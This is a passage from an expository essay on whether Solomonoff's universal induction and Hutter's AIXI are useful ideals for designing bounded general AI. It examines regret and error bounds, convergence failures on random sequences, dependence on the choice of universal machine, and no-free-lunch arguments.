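# Is universal induction a useful ideal for designing general AI? Guarantees in the limit and agents with bounded resources

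## Universal induction, AIXI and the argument from limits

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of how to predict the continuation of a sequence without knowing beforehand what produces it. The predictor considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and combines their forecasts, giving more weight to shorter programs. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff described the idea in 1960 and published it at length in 1964. Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. In the early 2000s, Marcus Hutter extended the theory from prediction to action and named the resulting agent AIXI.

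No computer can run universal induction or AIXI exactly. Their advocates acknowledge this and offer them as ideals. The dispute is over how useful these ideals are for designing a general AI with finite memory, speed and working life.

### Predicting one bit at a time

A source outputs a sequence of zeros and ones. Before seeing each bit, the predictor gives a probability that it will be a 1. Sterkenburg notes in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that the restriction to bits loses little generality to the extent that other learning problems can be recoded as the prediction of bits. Solomonoff gives two easy cases in *Algorithmic Probability* (2009). In the sequence 010101…, the rule "zero follows one and one follows zero" makes every forecast certain and correct. In a sequence where 70 per cent of the bits are zeros and there is no other structure, the best forecast is always a probability of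 0.7 for zero.

The hard part is that the predictor does not know which rule it faces. A Bayesian mixture deals with this by betting on many rules at once. Take a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability $\mu_i(x)$ to every finite string $x$, and give each a positive weight $w_i$, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture is

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x),$$

and its forecast that the next bit is a 1, after the string $x$, is the ratio $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$. Taking this ratio does all the learning. Hypotheses that gave the past bits a high probability come to make up most of the sum, and so they control the forecast.

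Suppose the list has only two entries, "the bits alternate, starting with 0", with weight 0.1, and "each bit is the toss of a fair coin", with weight 0.9. The string 0101 has probability 1 under the alternating rule and 1/16 under the coin, so after four bits their shares of the mixture are 64 and 36 per cent, and the forecast probability that the next bit is 0 is 0.82. After ten alternating bits, that forecast is 0.996. If the pattern then breaks, the alternating rule's weight falls to zero and stays there, so the mixture forecasts like a coin even if the new bits follow another simple pattern.

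It follows directly from the definition that $\xi(x)\ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$, so the mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that each hypothesis on the list gives it. This property is called dominance, and the theorems about universal induction rest on it. However, it gives a guarantee only for patterns on the list. The choice of list and weights is the predictor's inductive bias, meaning the assumptions by which it prefers some predictions to others that fit the data equally well. The usual view in machine learning is that every method has such a bias and will fail on data that do not suit it. Solomonoff proposed making the list long enough to include every pattern a computer could follow.

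### Every program as a hypothesis

A Turing machine is an idealised computer, a finite set of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other. Given a description of another machine followed by that machine's input, it produces the same output as that machine. An ordinary programming language can do the same if we ignore memory limits. We can therefore define "every hypothesis that a computer can express" exactly, as every program for some chosen universal machine $U$.

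We can also use $U$ to measure how simple an object is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print it. Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic information theory* contrasts two strings of 64 bits. One is "01" written 32 times, which can be reproduced from a description hardly longer than that phrase. The other begins 110010000110 and presumably has no description much shorter than itself. Changing the universal machine changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, though the constant can be large. Solomonoff reached this notion first, although it is named after Kolmogorov. The memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* quotes Kolmogorov as saying that he came to similar conclusions in 1963–1964, before learning of Solomonoff's work.

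Now feed the universal machine a program written by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff's universal prior, $M(x)$, is the probability that the output of this random program begins with $x$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum runs over the programs whose output starts with $x$, leaving out those that only add further bits to a shorter program that already prints $x$. A program that is ten bits shorter than another counts for 1,024 times as much. The Solomonoff predictor forecasts a 1 with probability $M(x1)/M(x)$. Of all the programs that would have printed the past, each with its weight, it takes the share that go on to print a 1. (The shares for 0 and for 1 can add up to less than one, because some programs print $x$ and then run on forever without printing anything more. Mathematicians therefore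 call $M$ a semimeasure and not a probability measure.)

It may look as if there were no room for chance here, since each program prints one fixed string. But a program can consist of a short description of a random source followed by the bits that record how the chances fell out. Add up all the programs of this kind and the result agrees, up to a constant factor, with a Bayesian mixture over all the probabilistic hypotheses that a computer can approximate from below (the "semicomputable" ones). Solomonoff's 2009 account starts from that second description. If a model takes $|R|$ bits to write down and gives the data so far a probability $S$, its weight is $2^{-|R|}S$, so the leading model is the one with the smallest value of

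$$|R|-\log_2 S.$$

An example shows how this trades simplicity against fit. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 bits are zeros. Their probability under the fair-coin model is $2^{-1000}$, which adds 1,000 to that model's score. A model of a coin that lands on zero 70 per cent of the time adds only about 881, so it scores better if its description is less than about 119 bits longer. With 50 bits in the same proportion, the saving is only about six bits, and the fair-coin model may well score better. A more complicated model overtakes a simpler one once there are enough data to make up for its extra length, and the statistician does not have to choose that point.

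However, no program can compute $M$, because no general method can determine whether a program that has been running for a long time will ever print the next bit. Running more programs for longer gives an estimate that rises towards the true value, but there is no way to know how far it still has to go.

### AIXI

AIXI applies the same prior to an agent that acts. In cycle $k$ the agent performs an action $a_k$, and its environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a number $r_k$, the reward (in chess, say, +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times). A hypothesis is now a program $q$ that takes the agent's actions as input and puts out observations and rewards. AIXI keeps every program that fits the whole history so far, weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, and takes the action that begins the plan with the highest expected total reward up to the end of its life in cycle $m$. The whole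 agent fits on one line, as Hutter shows in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). Write $e_i$ for the observation and reward of cycle $i$ taken together, and $M(e_{1:m}\,|\,a_{1:m})$ for the total weight of the programs that answer the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ with exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. The action that AIXI takes in cycle $k$ is then

$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}M(e_{1:m}\,|\,a_{1:m})\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m).$$

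The factor $M$ is the universal prior again, now over environments. In the rest of the line, each "max" represents a choice the agent will make, and each sum represents an average over what the environment may return. The two alternate until the last cycle, much as a chess program alternates between considering its own moves and its opponent's.

### What the advocates have claimed

In 1997 Solomonoff wrote that algorithmic probability, his name for the theory, could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction systems, a phrase that Sterkenburg takes as representative of the literature. According to Solomonoff's summary in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, another of his papers from that year presents the theory as an "ideal theoretical solution" to the problem of induction and proposes a series of increasingly powerful approximations for practical work. By 2009 he was arguing that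 incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". He granted that nobody can know how close an approximation is to the true value, but replied that practitioners hardly ever need to know this and can estimate future errors in the usual way, by testing the approximation on held-out data.

Hutter makes an equally large claim in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), which reports "strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". "Unbiased" presumably refers to the absence of adjustable parameters and to AIXI's single assumption about its environment, that a computable process generates it. The article also uses AIXI more modestly, as a definition. Hutter observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has said exactly what problem the driver has to solve. AIXI is a proposal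 for stating such problems exactly. In a 2011 letter reproduced in *Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, he called Solomonoff's distribution "a universal solution of the induction problem". The 2012 survey describes AIXI as a "gold standard" at which practical general-purpose programs should aim, but concedes that it is more a formal definition than an algorithm. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked at the Swiss institute where Hutter developed AIXI, went at least as far in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), writing that the theory identifies the limits of human and artificial intelligence and provides "a yardstick for any future approach to general AI".

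"Gold standard" has at least three meanings here. An ideal can be a recipe that engineers should copy as closely as their means allow, an upper bound on how well anything could perform, or a standard for judging which of two imperfect designs is better.

The Carnot cycle, the ideal heat engine of nineteenth-century physics, is useful as a bound and as a standard of comparison, but not as a design. It sets an upper limit on efficiency. With steam at 800 kelvin and cooling water at 300, no engine can turn more than 62.5 per cent of the heat into work. Engineers can also rank engines by how near they come to that limit, though the ranking helps only a buyer who cares about efficiency more than about power, weight or price. An engine that followed the cycle exactly would have to run infinitely slowly and would deliver no power, so anyone who needs power deliberately departs from it.

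The claims for universal induction divide along the same lines. Solomonoff's approximations use it as a recipe, searching in the available time for the set of models with the largest total weight and predicting with those. Schmidhuber treats it as an upper bound when he discusses limits. His term "yardstick" makes it a standard for ranking, as does Hutter's claim that the theory allows one to sort agents by their intelligence. Evidence that it works well in one of these roles is not yet evidence about the other two.

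### The argument

Critics have aimed mostly at the recipe and the ranking. Sterkenburg's version concerns predictors. The distinctive merit of the Solomonoff predictor is that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities whatever computable process generates the data. Any approximation that a computer can actually carry out must lose that merit, he argues, and the theory offers no guidance on which approximations do better than others in the shorter term. Extended from predictors to agents, the objection becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

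1. An ideal for the design of AI should help to rank the agents that people can build, by how well they do over the time they run.
2. The guarantees of universal induction concern unlimited data and unlimited computation.
3. A bounded agent, one with finite speed, memory and lifetime, has neither, and it does not inherit the guarantees.
4. Therefore the guarantees do not rank the agents that people can build.

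"Guarantees" here means theorems. For the Solomonoff predictor, these include the convergence just mentioned and an upper bound on its total error. For AIXI, they include several optimality results, which are harder to state, and Hutter himself considers some of them weaker than one would like. The conclusion concerns only these theorems, so someone could accept it and still think that the theory explains what induction is, or that it has given engineers good ideas.

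Premise 1 requires a standard for ranking, so a reader who values AIXI only as an upper bound can accept the whole argument without giving up that view. This is one reason to distinguish the three jobs.

Premise 2 combines two independent limits. A theorem about a predictor could hold after a thousand observations even if no computer could run the predictor. There could also be a fast, practical program whose only known theorem concerns infinitely many observations. A designer would lack enough computation in the first case and enough data in the second, so each half of the premise needs its own examination.

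Premise 3 depends mainly on the word "inherit". A theorem about the Solomonoff predictor doesn't automatically apply to a program built to resemble it, so that program needs its own proof or test. Solomonoff's answer was that approximations approach the ideal as the search continues, and that no other computable method comes with that assurance. He and Sterkenburg agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether an assurance about the search's limit is of any use to someone who has to stop after a finite time.

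The verdict also depends on what makes an agent general. Hutter defines the problem of AI as building systems with general rather than specific intelligence, able to solve a wide range of the problems that people think require human-level intelligence. He favours characterising intelligence as the ability to perform well in a large range of environments. A program that only plays chess, however well, is narrow on any reading of this, but other cases are less clear. One program might eventually learn any computable regularity, but need longer than any computer will last to learn chess. Another might learn fifty different games in a day, but never be able to learn a fifty-first. If generality is the range of environments in which an agent eventually does well, the slow learner is more general, and theorems about the limit are the right way to show it. If generality is the range of things an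 agent can do in its lifetime on the hardware it has, the fifty-game program is more general, and any criterion of generality must mention time and memory. Premise 1, with its "over the time they run", already leans towards the lifetime reading. A defender of universal induction who thinks of generality as eventual success will therefore object to Premise 1, before the theorems are considered.

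## What the prediction guarantee promises after finitely many observations

The convergence of universal induction's forecasts to the true probabilities follows from a stronger result, an inequality that already holds after ten observations. Premise 2 of the critics' argument is that the guarantees of universal induction concern unlimited data. This is true of convergence, since no finite record shows how close the forecasts have come to the true probabilities, but it is not true of the inequality.

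### Regret on every finite sequence

Each forecast can be scored by its log loss, which is $-\log_2 p$ bits if the predictor gave probability $p$ to the bit that then appeared. The loss is one bit when $p = 1/2$, two bits when $p = 1/4$, and zero when the forecast was certain and correct. An outcome of probability $p$ takes roughly $\log(1/p)$ bits to encode, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), so a predictor's total log loss on a file is about the size to which it could compress that file.

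Because a mixture's forecasts are ratios of successive values of $\xi$, multiplying them along a whole string $x$ cancels everything except $\xi(x)$. The mixture's total loss on $x$ is therefore $-\log_2\xi(x)$. By the same reasoning the loss of expert $i$, meaning hypothesis $i$ used as a forecaster in its own right, is $-\log_2\mu_i(x)$. The regret is the difference between the two losses, and Sterkenburg bounds it in one line with the dominance property, $\xi(x)\ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$:

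$$R_i(x)=\log_2\frac{\mu_i(x)}{\xi(x)}\le\log_2\frac{\mu_i(x)}{w_i\,\mu_i(x)}=\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The length of $x$ does not appear on the right-hand side, and neither does any assumption about where $x$ came from.

The earlier example had two hypotheses, the alternating rule with weight 0.1 and the fair coin with weight 0.9. The mixture can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind the alternating rule. On a string that does alternate, it is 2.68 bits behind after four observations and 3.31 after ten, so the learning is nearly over by then. The mixture can never fall more than 0.15 bits behind the coin, even on strings that alternate for a while and then stop.

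If the list contains every hypothesis a computer can express, each with weight $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of its shortest program, then the predictor's regret against any hypothesis in it is at most that hypothesis's $K$ bits. (The same holds for Solomonoff's $M$ up to an additive constant, and both the constant and $K$ depend on the choice of universal machine.) Over $n$ observations, regret averages at most $K/n$ bits per observation.

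The guarantee holds even when the expert is wrong. Suppose the data are tosses of a coin whose bias no program can compute, so that no hypothesis on the list describes the coin exactly. Laplace's rule forecasts a 1 with probability $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$ after $n_1$ ones in $n$ tosses. A short program can compute this rule, and its forecasts converge to the coin's bias, whatever that is. The universal predictor's total log loss never exceeds the rule's by more than the length of that program. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) makes this argument for every computable mixture and concludes that the universal predictor performs well even when its assumption of a computable source fails.

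### Solomonoff's bound on the squared errors

Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 does assume a computable source. Call it $\mu$, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The proof takes the regret against $\mu$ itself and averages it over everything $\mu$ might produce. This average is at most $K(\mu)$ bits, or $K(\mu)\ln 2$ in natural logarithms. It splits into one non-negative term for each step, and a standard inequality (Pinsker's) makes each term at least twice the expected square of the gap between the two forecasts. Hence, for every $n$,

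$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{E}\Big[\big(M(0\,|\,x_{<t})-\mu(0\,|\,x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before step $t$, and the additive constant for $M$ is again left out.

The forecasts converge because their squared errors have a finite sum, and infinitely many non-negative terms can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero. But errors that shrink towards zero don't always have a finite sum. For example, squared errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on tend to zero, but their sum grows without limit. A critic who describes the guarantee as "the forecasts converge" is therefore describing a weaker corollary of Solomonoff's theorem.

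The theorem bounds the average error over possible runs, so the error in a single run can be larger. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, show that a much larger error is unlikely. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities, and its expected total is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. The probability that the actual total exceeds this bound by $c$ or more is at most $e^{-c/2}$. For a source of 1,000 bits, the expected total is at most 693, and the probability that the actual total exceeds 713 is less than 1 in 20,000.

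### A source of 1,000 bits

Suppose that a program of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, prints the sequence, with no randomness involved. The predictor's total log loss is then at most 1,000 bits, however long the run. Every forecast that gives the true bit a probability below one half costs more than one bit, so there can be at most 1,000 such forecasts. The squared errors add up to at most 347. (The squared errors alone would allow 1,386 forecasts on the wrong side of one half, so the log-loss bound is the sharper one here.) Other thresholds work the same way:

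| Probability given to the true bit | Most forecasts that can fall below it | Share of a billion forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 6,579 | 0.0007% |
| 99% | about 69,000 | 0.007% |
| 99.9% | about 693,000 | 0.07% |

If an agent runs for a billion steps, the bound guarantees that more than 99.9 per cent of its forecasts will give the true bit a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. This is a strong assurance, and it doesn't depend on taking a limit. For an agent that runs for 500 steps, the bound gives no assurance, because it allows every forecast to be wrong.

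No better theorem could guarantee that the short-lived agent predicts well. For any predictor, there is a sequence in which each of the first 500 bits is the one the predictor considers less likely, and every later bit is zero. A program can print this sequence by listing the 500 bits and then adding zeros, which takes little more than 500 bits, well within the allowance of 1,000. So every predictor, universal or not, fails for 500 steps on some source within that allowance. Hutter notes more generally that, for most sources, a number of errors proportional to $K$ is unavoidable.

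With a noisy source, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes mistakes, so it is fair to compare the universal predictor with this informed predictor. Hutter proves that the square root of the universal predictor's expected number of errors exceeds the square root of the informed predictor's by at most $\sqrt{2K\ln 2}$, which is about 37 when $K$ is 1,000. If the informed predictor is wrong a quarter of the time, it makes 250 million errors over a billion steps, and the universal predictor makes at most about 1.2 million more. Over 500 steps, the informed predictor makes 125 errors, and the upper bound for the universal predictor is over 2,300, which exceeds the number of steps.

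Premise 2 is therefore false as worded, if it is read as a statement about data. Whether the guarantee has any value depends on how long the agent lives relative to the complexity of the source of its data, and both are finite.

A critic can reply that 1,000 bits is a toy, and that the source of a real agent's observations might take many millions. Hutter has an example of this kind. Every observation is the same picture, and the picture takes about a million bits to describe. The total bound allows errors approaching a million, although anyone who had seen the picture twice would expect it a third time. He therefore adds a bound on the errors still to come. After the observations $x_{1:n}$, the expected Hellinger total over all later steps is at most

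$$\big[K(\mu\,|\,x_{1:n})+K(n)\big]\ln 2$$

plus a constant, where $K(\mu\,|\,x_{1:n})$ is the length of the shortest program for the source that may read the past observations. Once the first picture is in the record, "print it again" is a complete description of the source, and only a handful of errors can remain.

Background knowledge shortens the description in the same way. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) concede that the constants become large when the rival is a specialised method that exploits such knowledge. They therefore give the universal machine all the information already available, so that a program counts as short if it is short given that information. They then prove that the regret against any rival is at most the information that the rival's code holds about the data, so a rival can do better only if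 its code already contains such information. This answers the complaint that $K$ is always hopelessly large. But nobody can compute how many bits of the source remain to be learned, so a designer cannot use the bound to certify that a particular agent will run long enough to learn them.

### What a finite total leaves open

A finite total error does not establish a rate of convergence, a time after which the errors stop, or success on the particular sequence at hand, though people easily assume it does.

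A finite total error does not give a rate, meaning a ceiling on the error at step $n$ that falls as $n$ grows. The errors could come at steps 10, 100 and 1,000, ever more rarely but no smaller. Hutter writes that after a fixed number of observations, the total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance". Even on a sequence of all ones, the error can rise at later steps. After $n$ ones, the Solomonoff predictor gives a zero a probability of $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. For most $n$ this is no more than about $1/n$, but it jumps whenever $n$ has a short description. It is higher at step $2^{20}$ than at a typical seven-digit step, and higher at step $2^{2^{20}}$, a number with over 300,000 digits, than at most thirty-digit steps.

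Hutter obtains a convergence rate by assuming more about the source. If the predictor considers only independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the expected error at step $n$ is at most a constant times $K/n$. The guarantee of a steady decline comes from that restriction, which a universal predictor lacks by definition.

The program "print $N$ zeros, then ones forever" shows why the complexity of a source gives no computable bound on when the predictor will finish learning. After $N$ zeros, the predictor gives the first 1 a probability of about $2^{-K(N)}$, so it makes a large error at step $N+1$. The program is short whenever $N$ has a short description, however large $N$ is, and the largest number that can be described in $k$ bits grows faster than any computable function of $k$. A bounded agent either stops running before the error occurs or loses only about as many bits as it takes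 to describe $N$, so the lack of a bound matters less to it than it may seem.

Newer results have the same form. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) contains a theorem about forecasts several bits ahead, for hypotheses that specify only a range for each probability. The expected number of times that the error exceeds a given size $\varepsilon$ is at most a constant divided by $2\varepsilon^2$. An engineer can use such a bound to plan for the number of errors over a long run, but not to predict when they will occur.

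### Failure on individual random sequences

When the source is deterministic, only one sequence is possible, and the bounds apply to it directly. When the source is random, convergence holds with probability one, so it can fail on some sequences as long as their combined probability is zero. It would be reassuring if these were all atypical sequences, such as endless heads from a fair coin. That would follow if the Solomonoff predictor converged on every Martin-Löf random sequence, one that passes every statistical test a computer could carry out. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) reports that a published proof of this convergence turned out to have a gap.

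Hutter and Muchnik showed that some universal predictors fail to converge to the true probabilities even on a sequence that passes every test of randomness. In their example, the source is a fair coin. They build a hypothesis tailored to one such sequence and mix it into a universal prior with a weight of, for instance, eight ninths. The resulting predictor is still universal because it gives every hypothesis a positive weight. But at a fixed proportion of steps, forever, it gives the next bit a probability of at least 2/3, when the true value is 1/2.

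Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, proved that every universal mixture fails to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequence, so the failure can't be blamed on lopsided weights. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extended Hutter and Muchnik's argument, and one of Lattimore and Hutter's, from the fair coin to a wider class of computable sources, and regards the result as further weakening the theory's claim to be a gold standard.

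This failure seems to matter little, at least for finite performance, because a fair coin produces these sequences with probability zero. Lattimore and Hutter also cite a known result that every universal predictor converges on sequences that pass a stricter set of tests, which may consult an oracle for the halting problem. The regret bound holds on the bad sequences too. Whenever the predictor gives 2/3 to the bit that then arrives, it gains about 0.42 bits on a forecaster that always says 1/2. It loses such gains elsewhere, and because the sequence passes every test that doesn't use the oracle, the predictor's net gain is bounded, as is its net loss. Its forecasts keep straying from 1/2 forever, but its total score stays within a constant of the score for always saying 1/2, so it hardly fails at prediction even though it doesn't find the true probabilities.

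Hutter and Muchnik constructed a mixture that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but it leaves out many of the hypotheses and so is no longer universal. Its rate of convergence is unknown, according to Lattimore and Hutter. A related theorem shows that any two Solomonoff predictors keep disagreeing on some sequence. Sterkenburg concludes from it that we cannot require a universal predictor to converge wherever some member of its pool does. He therefore defines optimality by regret, which does not require a limit.

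### Predicting selected bits

The guarantee has a more practical gap when only part of the data follows a rule. In some sequences, for example, each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and may not be computable by any program. A child would soon learn to predict the even-numbered bits, but Solomonoff's theorem does not apply because the sequence may have no computable source.

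The regret bound applies, but it limits the total loss rather than the loss on the copies alone. One expert on the list predicts the copies with certainty and gives probability 1/2 to every other bit, and the universal predictor's total loss is at most a few bits more than this expert's. But the odd-numbered bits may contain structure that the expert ignores. The predictor can then do better than the expert on those bits and worse by the same amount on the copies without violating the bound.

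Hutter (2010), in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, listed this as an open question. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) answered it in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. The answer depends on whether $M$'s two forecasts, which can total less than one, are rescaled to add up to one. Some authors do this, and it usually makes no difference. Here, the rescaled predictor eventually learns every computable pattern of this kind, whatever the other bits do. Without the rescaling, it can fail even on the copied bits. The theorem is only about the limit and gives no rate, so the critics' description is accurate in this case.

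In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) prove that if a program of $k$ bits can check a pattern, the squared errors on the selected bits have a finite total. Their upper bound on that total grows exponentially with $k$. For $k=1{,}000$ it has hundreds of digits, whereas Solomonoff's theorem for a fully computable source gives a bound of 347. They do not know whether a polynomial bound holds. They also point out that the 2011 proof relied on a result cited as a private communication, of which they could find no public version.

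The sum of the unsquared errors need not be finite. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some patterns the sum over $N$ bits can reach the order of $\log N/(\log\log N)^2$, even in a classification task where the correct label is always 0. This growth is extremely slow, though. For a billion bits the expression is only about 1 or 2, before multiplying by its unspecified constant.

Classification is the case of most practical interest. The data alternate between an input and its label, and only the forecasts of the labels count. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule for separating them is simple, but any realistic source of films is enormously complex, and the bound in Solomonoff's theorem grows with the complexity of both. For classifiers that run within a fixed time limit, they reduce the bound on the squared errors from an exponential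 to roughly the cube of $k$. This is a great improvement, but the formula has an unspecified constant that depends on the time limit, so it can't yet be used to calculate how many films an agent would have to see. They also mention a variant from reinforcement learning, called online algorithmic probability, in which the programs receive the inputs and produce only the labels. With that predictor, even the plain errors have a finite total, because the complexity of the films no longer affects the bound.

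## How the choice of universal machine changes the guarantee

The guarantee is useful only to an agent whose lifetime is long relative to $K$. Because $K$ depends on the machine that runs the programs, the choice of machine can determine whether the guarantee helps a particular agent.

### The length of an interpreter

The invariance theorem limits how far two machines can differ. Let $U$ and $V$ be universal machines. Since $U$ can simulate any machine, some program for $U$ reads programs for $V$ and runs them. Such a program is called an interpreter. If it is $c$ bits long, then $U$ can print whatever $V$ prints by running the interpreter on $V$'s program, so for every string $x$

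$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c.$$

Swapping the machines gives a bound in the other direction, with a different interpreter. The universal priors satisfy a matching inequality, $M_U(x)\ge 2^{-c}M_V(x)$. The total log loss of the predictor based on $U$ therefore exceeds that of the predictor based on $V$ by at most $c$ bits, however long the sequence.

Suppose the source from the previous section has a length of 1,000 bits on $V$, but the engineer has built the predictor on $U$, where an interpreter for $V$ takes 10,000 bits (1,250 bytes, which is small for an interpreter). The bound on the squared errors rises from 347 to 3,812, and the bound on the number of forecasts that favour the wrong bit rises from 1,000 to 11,000. Over a billion steps this hardly matters, since 11,000 is about 0.001 per cent of the total. But for an agent that makes only 5,000 forecasts, the theorem guarantees at least 4,000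 on the right side of one half with $V$ and allows all 5,000 to be wrong with $U$.

These are upper bounds. The source may well have a program for $U$ much shorter than 11,000 bits, but the theorem does not guarantee that it does.

Sterkenburg points out that the meaning of "up to a constant" depends on whether the machines or the sequence are chosen first. For two fixed machines, the difference per observation between their predictors shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. With $c=10{,}000$ in both directions, the probabilities that the two predictors give to a string of a million bits differ by a factor of at most 1.007 per bit, on (geometric) average. For a string of 1,000 bits, the same calculation allows a factor of 1,024 per bit, which is practically no restriction. If the machines are chosen after the sequence, the difference has no bound.

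### Any forecasts for a finite lifetime

A large constant only removes a guarantee. It does not show that the predictor will do badly. For actual failures we need a construction, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, supply one in a single line. Take any universal mixture $\xi$ and any computable distribution $\rho$, and form

$$\xi'(x)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho(x)+\varepsilon\,\xi(x).$$

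As in Hutter and Muchnik's example with the fair coin, the new mixture is still universal because the old weights have only shrunk by the factor $\varepsilon$. All the theorems therefore apply to it.

Let $\rho$ give the next bit a 90 per cent chance of being a 1, regardless of the earlier bits, and let $\varepsilon$ be $10^{-503}$. If the predictor sees only zeros, then after 499 of them $\rho$ has given the string a probability of $10^{-499}$. The old mixture gave it at most 1, which becomes at most $10^{-503}$ when multiplied by $\varepsilon$, so the old mixture's share of the forecast is no more than one in 10,000. The predictor has therefore given a 1 a probability of about 0.9 at each of the first 500 steps and been wrong every time, although the sequence is about as simple as a sequence can be. Soon afterwards the weights reverse and it begins to predict zeros.

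The regret bound holds throughout. Reducing the old mixture's weight to $10^{-503}$ raises the bound against the rule "always zero" by 1,671 bits, and the predictor incurs about 1,661 bits of that additional regret in 500 steps.

The same trick works for any $\rho$ that gives every string of the chosen length a positive probability, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Any set of forecasts for a finite lifetime is therefore, to whatever accuracy one likes, the forecasts of some universal predictor. By a theorem that Sterkenburg sets out, each of these mixtures is also the universal prior of some machine fed with coin tosses. On the machine that corresponds to the example, strings made mostly of ones are the ones with short programs. Until one has fixed the machine, the advice to prefer short programs selects no prediction at all. (Leike and Hutter use the construction mainly against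 AIXI, whose behaviour it can ruin for good.)

One would like to exclude such machines as unnatural. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and a reference machine. This would rule out the example, where every program of the old mixture carries a 1,671-bit penalty, but the choice of reference machine would still be arbitrary. They also describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to avoid choosing a reference machine. Müller imagined a random walk among universal machines, in which shorter interpreters make a step more likely. Natural machines would be those where the walk spends a large share of its time in the long run. The attempt failed because the walk has no stationary distribution, which is what would define these shares.

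### Two rules that fit three observations

A designer might choose the universal machine whose short programs have predicted well in the past. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience cannot be the ultimate justification for this choice, and they start by counting functions. Suppose that a function gives each of $n$ inputs one of $k$ values, and that a learner has seen its values at $m$ inputs. Then $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the observations. These functions divide equally among the possible values at any input the learner has not seen, with $k^{n-m-1}$ functions for each value. Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems, because a learner that does better than chance on some functions must do worse than chance on others.

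Their example uses the integers modulo 19, where counting wraps round from 18 to 0. A learner observes that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and has to predict $f(0)$. Most people would guess that $f(x)=x$, which gives 0. But the cubic

$$g(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

fits equally well, because the product is zero at all three observed inputs, and it predicts 9. Altogether about 288 quintillion functions fit, and 15 quintillion of them go with each possible value of $f(0)$. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights on all functions still gives each value a probability of 1/19 after the three observations, and would do so after eighteen.

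The standard advice in statistical learning theory is to choose a rule from a small class, since such a rule is unlikely to fit the data by luck. This seems to favour the straight line over a cubic, because there are 361 linear functions modulo 19 and 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, but there are also only 361 functions of the form $x^3-4x^2+ax+b$, including $g$. To the objection that nobody would pick that class without having seen the data, Ebtekar and colleagues reply that this only restates the preference for the straight line, because the theory's measures of size do not distinguish the two classes. They show in an appendix that one such measure, Rademacher complexity, stays the same when a fixed function is added to every member of a class.

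Description length can break the tie, but which function it favors depends on the machine. The formula for $g$ has to include 4, 8 and 11, and there are 969 ways to choose three numbers out of 19, so it needs about ten more bits than $f(x)=x$. A universal prior would therefore give $g$ about a thousandth of the weight it gives $f$. But on a machine that has $g$ as a basic instruction, programmers would have to write the identity function as $g(x)-(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, and the identity would need the extra ten bits.

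The same counting argument applies to learning to learn. If a learner sees a series of problems, each time with the whole function revealed, the series is itself one big function from each problem's number to its solution, so the theorem applies again. After a thousand problems whose solution was $f(x)=x$, the continuations that fit still divide equally among all $19^{19}$ possible solutions to the next. The argument also applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each compute one fixed function and survive a day only if they give the right answer to that day's input. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors of three days of selection do no better than chance on the fourth.

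The count shows that a learner who treats all functions as equally likely will never find a reason in the data to stop, so a bias toward some functions has to come from something other than the data. The count doesn't imply that all functions are equally likely, and nobody in this debate thinks they are.

### Information already held

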